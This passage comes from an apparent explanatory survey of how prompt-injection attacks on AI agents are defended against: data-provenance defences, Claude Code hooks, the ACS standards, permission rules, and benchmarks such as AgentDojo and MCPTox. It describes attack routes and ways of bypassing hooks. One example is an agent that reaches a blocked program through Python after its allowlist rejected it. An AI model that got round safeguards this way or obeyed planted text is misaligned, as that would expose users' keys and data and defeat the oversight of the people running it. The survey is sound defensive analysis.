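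Some defences track where data came from, so they don't have to recognise malicious text. One of them, ROPE, allows a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace that value back to the user, so rewording an injection doesn't get around the rule. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, attacks against ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time on every type of task, including those where the user didn't specify the action.

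This protection depends on someone writing the right rules, and strict rules can block legitimate work. ROPE lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points in those tests. CaMeL, which also tracks data, was the most effective defence overall, but it lowered task completion more than the other nine defences on four of the five models. It also did badly on Li and colleagues' tasks because it relies on a plan made at the start, and those tasks required the agent to change its plan as it learned more.

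## How do enforcement hooks work, and which actions escape them?

A firewall's verdict provides protection only if something blocks the tool calls that the firewall rejects. In a coding agent, a hook can do this because the harness waits for the hook's result before it runs the call.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives an example of a hook that blocks a dangerous deletion. In the example, the model asks to run the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which would delete a folder and everything in it.

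1. Claude Code pauses and writes out the tool's name and arguments in a standard format.
2. It checks whether any hook applies. This one covers the shell tool, and only `rm` commands.
3. It starts the hook's script and passes it the whole command.
4. The script finds `rm -rf` and prints a "deny" decision with a reason.
5. Claude Code cancels the call and shows the model the reason, so the model can try something else.

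If the script had found nothing wrong and printed nothing, the command would have gone on to Claude Code's usual permission checks, which might still ask the user to approve it. A hook can send the details to a web service or a language model instead of running a script.

In the note-taking example, the rule against calls that mention the `.ssh` folder would likewise stop the agent from reading the key but still let it save the meeting summary.

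### A rule in the prompt and a rule in a hook

The developer could instead write "never read private keys" in the agent's instructions. The model would probably comply most of the time, but nothing would force it to. As Microsoft points out, the instruction is only text in the model's context, alongside anything an attacker has planted there.

A hook runs outside the model. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) explains that an injection may cause the model to request a harmful call, but the request still has to pass the hook's check. The hook protects less when it relies on a second language model to decide, because the attacker's text may mislead that model too.

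*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) measured how well a hook enforces the rule that an agent should use the latest release of any software package it adds to a project. Old releases often contain known vulnerabilities, and models tend to use old version numbers from their training data. Existing guidance recommends prompting the agent to prefer the latest stable release. The YUL hook instead looks up each package in the official registry before the agent's change reaches the disk. If the version is out of date, the hook blocks the change and gives the agent the correct version.

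Without the hook, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an old version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, Opus corrected itself in 39 of 42 such runs and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. The study didn't test agents given the rule only as a prompt, so it doesn't show how much better the hook is than an instruction.

The hook also enforces the rule when an older release is the better choice. Both agents sometimes chose an older release because the newest one was incompatible with the rest of the project. Some teams also wait a few days before adopting a new release, in case an attacker has tampered with it.

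### When the hook itself fails

Hooks are programs, and programs crash. A *fail-open* design lets the action go ahead when the check fails, while a *fail-closed* design blocks it.

Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open. If the script is missing, crashes or takes too long, the tool call normally continues to the usual permission checks. An exit code of 2 blocks the call, but an exit code of 1, the conventional sign that a program has failed, doesn't by itself. Since version 2.1.295, developers can opt to have a failed hook block the action.

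A working hook can also fail to run. In Claude Code, a hook needs the pattern `mcp__memory__.*` to cover every tool on a server named "memory"; the shorter `mcp__memory` matches no tool. Anthropic describes the filter that limits a hook to particular shell commands as best-effort, and recommends the built-in permission rules for anything that must always be blocked.

These mistakes are easy to overlook because the agent keeps working normally. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) first reported that a set of hooks mechanically enforced a testing rule. According to a later correction, the hook shipped with the tool had crashed on every call and enforced nothing. The only way to be sure that a hook works is to attempt a forbidden action and check that the harness refuses it.

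Failing open is reasonable when the main worry is an honest mistake by the agent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple checks that compare a proposed call with a company's rules and the current state of its database. If a check crashes, the call goes ahead, so that bugs in the checks don't block legitimate work. But when the worry is an attacker, failing open gives the attacker a reason to look for input that crashes the hook. A fail-closed hook would block the call after a crash, and that interruption is usually less harmful than a stolen key.

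### Two standards called ACS

Each agent framework has its own kind of hook. *Before the Tool Call* lists different hook points for OpenClaw, Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI, so a company that uses several of them may have to write the same rule several times. Two projects from 2026, both with the initials ACS, try to fix this.

Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification in June. The specification defines eight points at which the host can ask for a decision:

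- when a session starts and when it ends
- when the user's input arrives
- before the model receives its context, and after it replies
- before a tool runs, and after it returns a result
- before the final answer goes out

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* applies this to an agent that must not email people outside the company. For example, the agent might try to email `partner@example.net`.

1. Before running the `send_email` tool, the host sends ACS a snapshot of the situation, including the tool's name and arguments.
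2. ACS reads a configuration file, called a manifest, to find out which policy applies at this point.
3. It converts the snapshot into a standard format and runs the policy, which is written in Rego, a language for access rules.
4. The policy finds that the recipient's address ends in `@example.net` and returns "deny", with the reason `external_recipient_blocked`.
5. The host doesn't run the tool, and the email never leaves.

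Another rule in the tutorial redacts a tracking token from an email and lets the rest through. Python and JavaScript programs can use the same manifest and policy files and get the same verdict.

The tutorial's policy is much weaker than its description suggests, though. It allows everything by default and blocks only addresses at `example.net`. A message to any other outside domain would go through, as would one sent with a mail tool under a different name. ACS can ensure that the host gets a decision from the policy, but not that the policy is sound. A real policy should allow only the company's own domains.

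Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes ACS as failing closed, meaning that it returns "deny" if the manifest is broken or the policy crashes. But ACS stores nothing between decisions, so the host has to supply all the information the policy needs. In the note-taking example, a policy could stop the agent from saving notes after it has opened a private key, but only if the host recorded that event and included it in the snapshot. The specification is still in public preview and may change.

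The other project, the Agent Control Standard, launched on 27 May 2026, coordinated by people from the security company Zenity. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* says it defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies can work through them.

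In this design, the host sends each proposed action to a separate "Guardian Agent", which returns a verdict. The Agent Control Standard's launch statement lists three verdicts: "allow", "deny" and "modify". *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds two more, asking about an action and deferring it. Fogel works for Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors.

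| | Agent Control Specification | Agent Control Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Microsoft | OWASP's GenAI Security Project |
| Where it places hooks | Session start and end, input, model calls, tool calls, output | Session start and end, user messages, tool calls, responses, memory access, document retrieval, starting a subagent |
| What it standardises | The manifest, the policy's input, the verdicts, and what happens on failure | How platforms expose hooks, plus formats for logs and for a live inventory of the agent's parts |
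| What it leaves to others | The rules, the record of earlier events, and carrying out the verdict | The rules, and how each vendor implements the controls |

The hook for memory access could help against poisoned memories, which a check on tool calls may miss. However, Fogel says that a simple deployment can implement only a small mandatory core of the Agent Control Standard, so buyers can't tell everything a product checks from its claim to support the standard. At launch, the project was still extending the standard to coding agents.

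### Actions that never reach the hook

A hook controls only the actions that pass through it. If the developer attaches the `.ssh` rule only to the file-reading tool, the agent can read the key with a shell command. If the rule covers every tool but searches the arguments for `.ssh`, the agent can write a script that assembles the folder's name from pieces. The hook then receives a harmless-looking request to run the script, which opens the key.

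Zhu and colleagues recorded a similar case in HarnessSecurity-Bench. A project's instructions falsely told the agent that it had to run a checking program. Qwen Code was set to allow only approved commands, and it correctly rejected the program. After finishing the legitimate tests, the agent ran the same program through Python, which was on the approved list, and all three of the attacker's intended effects occurred. In another run, the agent finished the task without the program.

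The agent in that case was trying to complete what looked like a required step. A refusal can prompt a capable agent to look for another way, even if the agent isn't malicious. Fawcett's correction describes the same weakness in its test hooks, which covered the editing tools but not shell commands or Python scripts that changed the same files.

New features can also create ways around hooks. For example, Claude Code's Monitor tool can also start shell commands, but hooks on the ordinary shell tool did not cover those commands until version 2.1.314.

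Delegating a task can also bypass a hook. In Claude Code, hooks from the user's settings also run when a *subagent*, a helper started by the main agent, calls a tool. But a hook defined in a subagent's own file runs only while that subagent is active. Cloud sessions don't read the personal settings file on the user's computer, so hooks stored there don't protect them. And if an agent passes a task to another company's agent, that agent's tool calls happen in a different harness.

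One response is to check actions at a lower level. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file. It does this while a tool is running, before the operating system carries out the request. A fixed profile supplies general rules, and a language model judges whether an access is necessary and safe for the task. AgentBouncer stores the model's decisions and reuses them during the same run.

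This approach could catch the script that opens the SSH key, however the script spells the path, and still let its harmless actions proceed. But a language model decides the unclear cases, which brings back some of a firewall's uncertainty.

### What 40 coding agents offer

Most developers will probably rely on their harness's built-in controls instead of writing hooks. Zhu and colleagues identified ten such controls and checked 40 harnesses for each, which gave 400 combinations. Three language models and two researchers rated each combination from source code and official documents. At least three of the five had to agree on a rating, and the researchers settled the 18 cases without a majority.

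Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 combinations and absent in 83. The other 112 were unresolved because the evidence was missing or contradictory. More than half of the combinations for closed-source products were unresolved, compared with 16% for open-source ones, so customers often can't tell what protection they have. Prompt-injection filtering was the hardest mechanism to verify. They confirmed it in only four harnesses and couldn't determine whether any of the 13 closed-source products had it.

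Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 were *opt-in*, meaning that users had to turn them on. That count includes auto-approve, which removes protection and is therefore safer as opt-in. It was opt-in in 26 of the 30 harnesses that had it. Excluding auto-approve, 83 of 175 mechanisms (47%) were opt-in. Read-only mode was nearly always opt-in, while permissions for MCP tools and audit logs were usually on by default.

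### What happens when the controls are on

To test whether controls stop attacks, which a feature list can't show, Zhu and colleagues built 23 coding tasks and ran them 2,500 times in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They planted attacks in project files, tool descriptions, stored records and outside services. Many looked like ordinary steps in the work, such as uploading a file before a release.

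After each run, automatic checks measured how much of the real task the agent had completed and how many of the effects the attacker wanted had occurred. The percentages below are shares of these checks, and most runs involved several.

| Mechanism | What it does | Attack success, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | Skips requests for confirmation | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
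| Network isolation | Blocks connections outside an approved set | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | Prevents lasting changes | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | Runs only approved commands without further checks | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | Blocks listed dangerous commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path restriction | Limits which files the agent can read or change | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
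| MCP permissions | Limits which outside tools the agent can call | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Project trust | Limits what an untrusted project can load | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Injection filter | Flags or removes planted instructions | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Audit log | Records actions for later review | Not tested | Not tested |

Each mechanism was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the rows are not a ranking. The command denylist did very well on two tasks where the dangerous commands were on its list. It might do much worse against an attacker who chose other commands.

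Network isolation stopped nearly every attack but reduced completed work by 24.5 percentage points. Almost all of the task checks that failed as a result required the network. In one task, the agent had to install a package, and the attack ran during the installation, so blocking the connection prevented both. Read-only mode had a similar problem, and there were few attacks for it to prevent, since only 10 of 120 attack checks had succeeded without it.

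Some restrictions barely interfered with the agents' work. The command denylist even improved it, partly because without the denylist, one attack tricked agents into copying a signing key into a report, which spoiled the report. Project trust lowered task completion by 20 points, entirely because Gemini CLI refused to start in an untrusted project. The other four harnesses completed all their task checks, and attack success on them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

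Only gptme could be tested with the injection filter on and off. With the filter on, successful attack checks fell from 16 to 14 out of 60, a change too small to show that the filter helped. This isn't surprising, because the filter looks for explicit injection phrases and adds a warning, while the attacks were disguised as routine steps.

Controls with the same name could also vary widely in effectiveness between agents. Path restriction reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. A command allowlist reduced it from 93.3% to 18.3% in Qwen Code, but only from 100% to 95% in gptme. A company that requires path restriction in all its coding agents may therefore get strong protection in one product and none in another.

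The result for auto-approve depends partly on who reviews the requests. When the setting was off, another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed each one in place of a person. A developer who approves everything would get results closer to the 95.6%. Auto-approve brought little benefit in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, where the share of completed task checks changed by less than three percentage points.

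Every agent in these tests ran on the model GLM-5.2. The comparisons show that the settings mattered for this model, but the sizes of the effects may not carry over to others. A model that ignored the planted instructions more often would have lower attack rates to begin with, so the controls would have less to prevent.

### Checking permission instead of intent

Command lists and path limits are fairly blunt rules. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tests more precise ones, which ask whether a particular caller has permission to use a particular tool on a particular resource. The study defines eight rules:

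- Text in a tool's description can't grant permission.
- A user's approval can't replace a missing permission.
- The check applies to the resource that the tool would really open, whatever the request calls it.
- Permissions belong to a specific caller, who may have received them from someone else.
- Each permission covers only certain actions and resources, and can expire or be withdrawn.
- In an explicit transfer, labelled data can go only to a destination that accepts it.
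- Every refusal leaves a record.
- The request must follow the protocol, and an approval works only once.

Liu wrote 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows to test these rules. A program sent the harmful requests directly, so the results don't depend on whether an attack works on a language model.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, out of 18 | Legitimate workflows completed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
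| No checks on execution | 18 | 25 |
| Description scans, ownership checks and approval prompts, with every prompt accepted | 11 | 24 |
| The same, with every prompt declined | 3 | 14 |
| All eight rules | 0 | 25 |

Accepting every approval prompt let most attacks through, while declining every prompt blocked much of the real work and still let three attacks through. A mistaken click does less damage under a permission rule, because the user can't accidentally authorise an agent to send data to an address if the agent has no permission to send it there.

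Two separately built systems, a single program called HCP and a gateway working with a server, enforced the eight rules and got the same perfect score. This suggests that the rules matter more than the architecture. But Liu designed the rules, both systems and the test cases, so the score mainly shows that the systems work as intended.

Liu also removed HCP's checks one at a time. Without the permission check, six attacks succeeded. Removing several other checks allowed no new attacks, though some of these proved necessary in separate, narrower tests. In a small benchmark, a check can look useless only because no test case depends on it.

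In tests with live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol received the planted text in 141 of 144 attacked sessions but never tried to carry out the attack. Without protection, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached four of the attacker's goals, including transferring money and posting a secret on a web page. With the rules in place, it reached none, and the two systems blocked all ten of its calls that served an attack. This is encouraging, but there were too few attempts to estimate how much the rules lower the attack rate in general.

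The rules added less than a millisecond to a typical tool call, while GPT took 4.6 seconds to produce a typical response. The bigger problem was that the systems also blocked 40 calls that had nothing to do with an attack, often because the agent chose a different date, title or channel name from the one in the permission. In 13 sessions, the agent failed a task that it had completed in the matching session without protection.

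These permissions came from the benchmark's own solutions to the tasks. Someone writing a policy for a real agent has no such solutions and has to guess which actions the agent will need. A policy that leaves out a needed action will block useful work, and allowing extra actions will leave more room for an attack.

Permissions for single calls also can't track information from one call to the next. In one of Liu's tests, a program had permission to read a sensitive note and to write to a certain destination. The rules blocked an explicit transfer of the note to that destination, but they allowed the program to read the note and then write the same text there as an ordinary argument.

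The note-taking attack could exploit the same gap. If the rules let the agent read any file and save notes, they allow each call in the attack, and the key leaks.

Liu tested two ways to close this gap. With *sealed reads*, the agent receives a reference to sensitive data instead of the text. This stopped the leak but also kept the agent from showing the data to a user who had a good reason to see it. A *session budget* limits where the agent can send anything after it has read something sensitive. This also stopped the leak, but in another test it blocked an unrelated meeting summary meant for a partner because the agent had read a calendar earlier. In the running example, a session budget could stop the agent from sending out the key, but it might also block the meeting summary the developer asked for.

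## What do benchmarks test, and what do they leave out?

Most of the live firewall tests described above, and Liu's live test of permission rules, used the AgentDojo benchmark. The meaning of their results depends on the attacks AgentDojo includes and its criteria for a successful attack.

### How AgentDojo builds a test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools and a *state*, which is all the data the tools can read or change, such as emails and bank balances.

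Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask how many appointments they have on a certain day, while the attacker wants the agent to email a security code to an outside address.

1. The benchmark fills the inbox and calendar with made-up data and puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a calendar entry.
2. The agent works on the user's request, calling tools until it is finished.
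3. A *utility function* looks at the agent's answer and at how the state has changed, and decides whether the agent completed the user's task.
4. A *security function* checks whether the attacker's goal was met, in this case whether the code went to the outside address.

Both functions are ordinary programs. Some other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

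AgentDojo reports three scores: the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate. The first two are needed because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

The 2024 version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gave 629 security tests. Many tests therefore share a task or a goal, so they are less varied than a count of 629 implies. The 144 tests in the bank setting, for example, come from 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals.

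An attack counted as a failure in a benchmark may still do harm. In the travel setting, one attack aimed to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The GPT-4o agent never did both, so the success rate was 0%, but it often did one.

Small changes to an attack can also affect how often it succeeds. Against GPT-4o, an injection succeeded 45.8% of the time when it addressed the agent as "the model", but 23.7% of the time when it used the name "Claude" instead.

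### Where AgentDojo stands now

AgentDojo is still widely used. Researchers testing a new defence can add it to the agent and compare the scores, as *StepGuard* (2026) did with a model that checks tool calls before they run. Inspect Evals, the UK government's evaluation library, includes a version of *AgentDojo*. Another version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixes some bugs in the original tasks.

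The benchmark has also grown. *SecOPD* (2026) used version 1.2.1, which has 949 security tests. All 320 new tests are in the office workspace, which now accounts for 59% of the total, up from 38%. This can change a model's overall score even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in the workspace, 58% in Slack, 43% in travel and 39% in banking, which are roughly the averages in a recent test of 13 models. The overall rate would be 32% with the 2024 mix of tests and 25% with the new mix. A comparison of two defences is only fair if both were tested on the same version.

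AgentDojo's standard attack has become too weak against some current models to reveal much about a defence. Ma and colleagues found that it succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Pro with no defence. Their adaptive attack succeeded 8.2% of the time against the same model protected by PIGuard, more often than the standard attack did against the unprotected model.

NIST, the US standards agency, reported a similar problem with an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks developed specifically for it succeeded far more often than the older ones. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks and test defences against more than the standard one.

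### Four benchmarks for MCP

In AgentDojo, the tools are honest and the attacker's text is in the data they return. In the note-taking example, the attacker controls the tool itself. Several benchmarks for MCP include attacks of this kind. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe how four of them choose their attacks:

| Benchmark | Attacks it includes |
|---|---|
| MCPTox | Tool poisoning, with malicious instructions in a tool's metadata |
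| MSB | Attacks at each stage of using a tool, from planning to running it and handling its response |
| MCPSecBench | Attacks on several parts of an MCP system, tested against real tools |
| MCP-SafetyBench | Attacks by way of the server, the host or the user, in tasks with many steps and several servers |

MCPTox has the narrowest range. Its attacks work without the poisoned tool ever running, as in Invariant's email demonstration. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer cleans only tool results, so it would probably do badly on MCPTox but might do well on the MSB attacks that put malicious text in a tool's response.

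MCP-SafetyBench is much broader. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 20 types of attack in five subject areas, and that attacks on the host succeed more than 80% of the time on average. A single overall score could hide large differences between those types, so a developer worried about one type of attack would need the results for that type.

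Scores can also depend on details that have little to do with the threat. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) added threatening words to tool names without changing the attacks. This shifted attack success considerably on MCPTox and Agent Security Bench, but hardly at all on AgentDojo. A model that avoids a tool with a suspicious name may do much worse when an attacker gives the tool an ordinary name.

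### The same attack in a different place

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the location of an injection matters. It adds an attacker-controlled tool to AgentDojo's tasks and compares two locations on 13 models. Half of the tests put the malicious text in the tool's result, and the other half put identical text in the tool's description.

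| Model | Attack success, text in tool result | Attack success, text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |

Someone comparing GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash only on attacks placed in tool results would choose Gemini, even though it was far more vulnerable to attacks placed in tool descriptions. Moving the attack text from tool results to tool descriptions changed the order of 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models.

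Most models had no large hidden weakness, though. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate for tool results with the higher of its two rates and found a median difference of 1.4 percentage points. The average difference was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4.

An agent reads every tool description at the start, but it reads a tool's result only if it calls the tool. Some of the low rates for tool results may therefore come from agents that never read the malicious text. The difference between the two locations would still matter in practice, because a real attacker can choose the one that works best.

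### What 40 benchmarks cover

Li and colleagues searched for agent-safety benchmarks published up to March 2026 and found 40 that test how agents behave. They recorded which of ten risks each benchmark was mainly designed to measure, and counted some benchmarks under more than one risk.

| Risk | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting, for example by colluding | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | 7 |
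| Autonomy and loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5 |
| Misuse of tools by the agent | 5 |
| Harmful requests from the user | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in unacceptable ways | 4 |
| Harm to the agent's surroundings, including through malicious tools and servers | 3 |
| Robustness, such as behaving consistently when the wording changes | 0 |

Seven benchmarks touch on robustness as a side issue. The zero means that none has it as a main aim.

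These counts are a poor guide to how well researchers have tested each risk. Li and colleagues define the ninth category to include malicious MCP servers, but all three benchmarks in it test robots or simulated agents dealing with household hazards, so none of them covers malicious servers.

The number for prompt injection is also too low, because the catalogue includes MCP-SafetyBench but leaves out MSB, MCPSecBench and MCPTox. One author assigned the risks and language models then flagged possible mistakes, but no other person independently checked the assignments.

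The benchmarks also use similar methods. Of the 40, 34 run in sandboxes with limited realism, and only five use more realistic containers or live systems. Twenty-four measure only safety, not whether the agent completes its tasks, which is the same flaw that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in InjecAgent.

The memory benchmarks mostly test deliberate attacks, but an agent can also lose important information by accident. When a conversation gets too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests for this.

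### Do benchmarks agree about which models are safe?

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out harmful requests from its user, while AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often it obeys planted instructions. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

Li and colleagues used a statistic called *Kendall's W* to measure how similarly the four benchmarks ranked the models. Each model gets a rank on each benchmark, with 1 for the safest, and its four ranks are added together. One model couldn't finish AgentHarm, which left 11 models with an average total of 24. If the benchmarks agreed perfectly, the totals would be 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 44. If the rankings were unrelated, most totals would be fairly close to 24. W is the sum of the totals' squared distances from 24, divided by what that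 sum would be with perfect agreement, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94. Unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time, so the test gives no evidence that the benchmarks agree.

Benchmarks can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they may test different skills. A model may reliably refuse harmful requests from its user but miss an instruction hidden in an email. Two benchmarks of the same risk should agree more closely, but this test can't show whether AgentDojo and InjecAgent do. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them.

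The AgentDojo scores also look wrong. Li and colleagues report that every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Sakib and colleagues ran 403 attacks on GPT-5.4 with the malicious text in tool results, and none succeeded. The setups differed, but probably not enough to explain such a gap.

Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. In the original AgentDojo, the security function checks whether the attacker's goal was met. If their software followed the same convention, the rate they calculated is the share of attacks that failed, and their ranking is reversed.

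With the standard correction for ties, the published scores give a W of about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column would raise it to about 0.56, which is moderate agreement. Much of the increase comes from one model, Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe on all four benchmarks. Until someone checks the scoring, the reported W of 0.10 is weak evidence that benchmarks disagree.

### Attacks that wait for a later session

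AgentDojo starts each test with a fresh agent, so it can't test an attack that plants something in one session and does harm in another. Debenedetti and colleagues note that it also doesn't cover users giving an agent several tasks in a row, where an injection could tell the agent to wait until it has the tools the attacker needs.

Chu examined ten benchmarks and found that none tests attacks that unfold across sessions or stay inactive until triggered. Without such a test, there is no standard way to tell whether a defence against poisoned memory works.

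The two surveys looked at different things, so this need not conflict with the seven memory benchmarks that Li and colleagues counted. Only one of the seven, Agent Security Bench, is among Chu's ten, and Chu judged that its attacks finish within a single session. Chu discusses another, MINJA, as an attack method. MINJA plants malicious records in an agent's memory through ordinary-looking queries, and Li and colleagues report that 98.2% of its attempts to plant them succeeded.

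Newer benchmarks have started to test attacks that last beyond a single session. *After the Attacker Leaves* (October 2026) introduced CarryoverBench, which has 101 attack tasks in 12 families. It separately measures whether the attacker's text gets into something that outlasts the session, such as a file, and whether the stored text later makes the agent do harm.

The distinction matters when comparing defences. Suppose attackers plant their text in 20% of attempts, and 90% of planted texts later cause harm. The overall attack success rate is then 18%. A defence that halves the planting rate lowers the overall rate to 9%, but text planted before the defence was in place would still cause harm 90% of the time.

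The three defences in the CarryoverBench study worked almost entirely by keeping malicious text from being saved. Once the text had been saved, little stopped it from working on most of the five models tested. The first session usually looked normal, with the agent finishing the user's task, writing a file and closing. The attacks were less effective in a second harness, Hermes, but some still worked. This suggests that the way a harness loads saved files matters as well as the model.

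Two more benchmarks followed in November. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests poisoning through an agent's memory, and *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests prompt injection across sessions. Chu's finding was about benchmarks available in spring 2026, so it no longer describes the whole field.

A memory test may leave out the stage where malicious entries are planted. Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench* gives the agent a memory that already contains such entries and checks whether it can still answer questions correctly, so a defence that prevents suspicious text from being saved would get no credit. This part of the benchmark has only ten examples, so even an agent that passed all ten could have a true failure rate as high as about 26%.

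### 25% or 80%?

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, tried to measure what share of possible attacks benchmarks cover. They built a list of 507 attack types from 932 papers on attacks against language models, and added some types from their own reasoning about threats. They then sorted the list into a grid. The four rows are the attacker's aims: getting harmful output, taking control of tools, stealing information, and disrupting the service. The six columns are ways of getting past a defence, such as persuasion, disguised text or indirect injection.

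Three major benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%). But those six cells contain about 80% of the attack types, because researchers have concentrated on the same areas.

Both figures are correct, but they weight attacks differently. The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, although one cell contains 125 attack types and another only one. The 80% figure gives more weight to popular research topics, which aren't necessarily the greatest dangers. Neither accounts for how often attacks happen in practice or how much damage they do.

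The 80% figure can also mislead, because a benchmark counts as covering a cell even if it doesn't test everything in it. HarmBench accounts for four of the six cells, which contain 364 attack types, but it uses only 18 attack methods.

Both figures overstate coverage for someone protecting an agent, because HarmBench tests whether a model produces harmful output and doesn't involve tools. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, which contain 45 of the 507 attack types. These two benchmarks alone cover about 8% of the cells and 9% of the attack types.

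HarmBench shares no cells with the other two benchmarks, but those two share cells with each other, although Iyer and colleagues say that the three have none in common. They also checked three more benchmarks, which added no new cells. None of the six tests attacks that disrupt a service, although published attacks can make a model use up to 46 times as many tokens while reasoning, which could be expensive. But six benchmarks are a small sample, and SafeRAG, which is in Li and colleagues' catalogue, tests a form of denial of service against systems that retrieve documents.

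### What a defence's score leaves out

A defence's score doesn't measure how well it handles threats that the benchmark omits. Sakib and colleagues showed this by testing three of AgentDojo's own defences on its banking tasks with three models.

| Defence | Attack success, text in tool result | Attack success, text in tool description | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
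| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking tool results as untrusted data | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Hiding tools the task doesn't seem to need | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

On a benchmark that puts attacks only in tool results, repeating the user's request would appear to prevent over 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and to help the agent finish more tasks. Repeating the request did nothing to stop attacks that put the same text in a tool description. Hiding tools stopped both kinds of attack, but the agents then completed fewer than half as many tasks.

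Two benchmarks of "prompt injection" can test different things, so a buyer needs to know where each one places the malicious text, whether the attacker can adapt to the defence, and whether the harm can occur in a later session. Chu notes that most security evaluations don't report false alarms.

Results also depend on the harness. HarnessSecurity-Bench found that controls with the same name could work well in one coding agent and fail in another. A score from AgentDojo's simulated bank may not carry over to a coding assistant that can run shell commands.

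Benchmarks can also make a security tool look worse than it is. Pinning would catch the changed description in the note-taking example. But if a benchmark used a poisoned description from the start, there would be no change to detect, and pinning would score zero. To measure pinning's value, a benchmark would have to change the description after the agent's owner had approved a harmless version.

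## How much do the tools overlap on paper?

A team that already runs a scanner may want to know whether a firewall would cover anything new. Several papers from March and April 2026 contain tables that mark which threats each tool covers. The marks are based on the tools' capabilities, not on test results.

### Five tools and 38 threats

MCP-38, by Shen and colleagues, has the simplest table. It marks which of the paper's 38 threats each of five products covers. The products are three scanners and two proxies, and the source cited for each is its own website or code repository. The table has 17 marks, which cover ten of the 38 threats.

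| Threat | What happens | Scanners | Proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection (MCP-07) | Unchecked text runs as a shell command | Enkrypt AI, AI-Infra-Guard | Akto |
| Path traversal (MCP-08) | A file tool opens files outside its permitted folder | Enkrypt AI | Akto |
| Data aggregation leakage (MCP-25) | The agent combines harmless facts into a sensitive one | MCP-Scan | Akto, Promptfoo |
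| Tool description poisoning (MCP-10) | A description contains hidden instructions | Enkrypt AI, MCP-Scan | None |
| Tool shadowing (MCP-13) | A malicious tool imitates a trusted tool's name | MCP-Scan | None |
| Rug pull (MCP-16) | A tool turns malicious after approval | MCP-Scan | None |
| Resource exhaustion (MCP-33) | An attacker makes the agent run up costs | Enkrypt AI | None |
| Sandbox escape (MCP-37) | Code breaks out of its closed-off environment | AI-Infra-Guard | None |
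| Data exfiltration (MCP-24) | The agent passes sensitive data to an attacker | None | Akto, Promptfoo |
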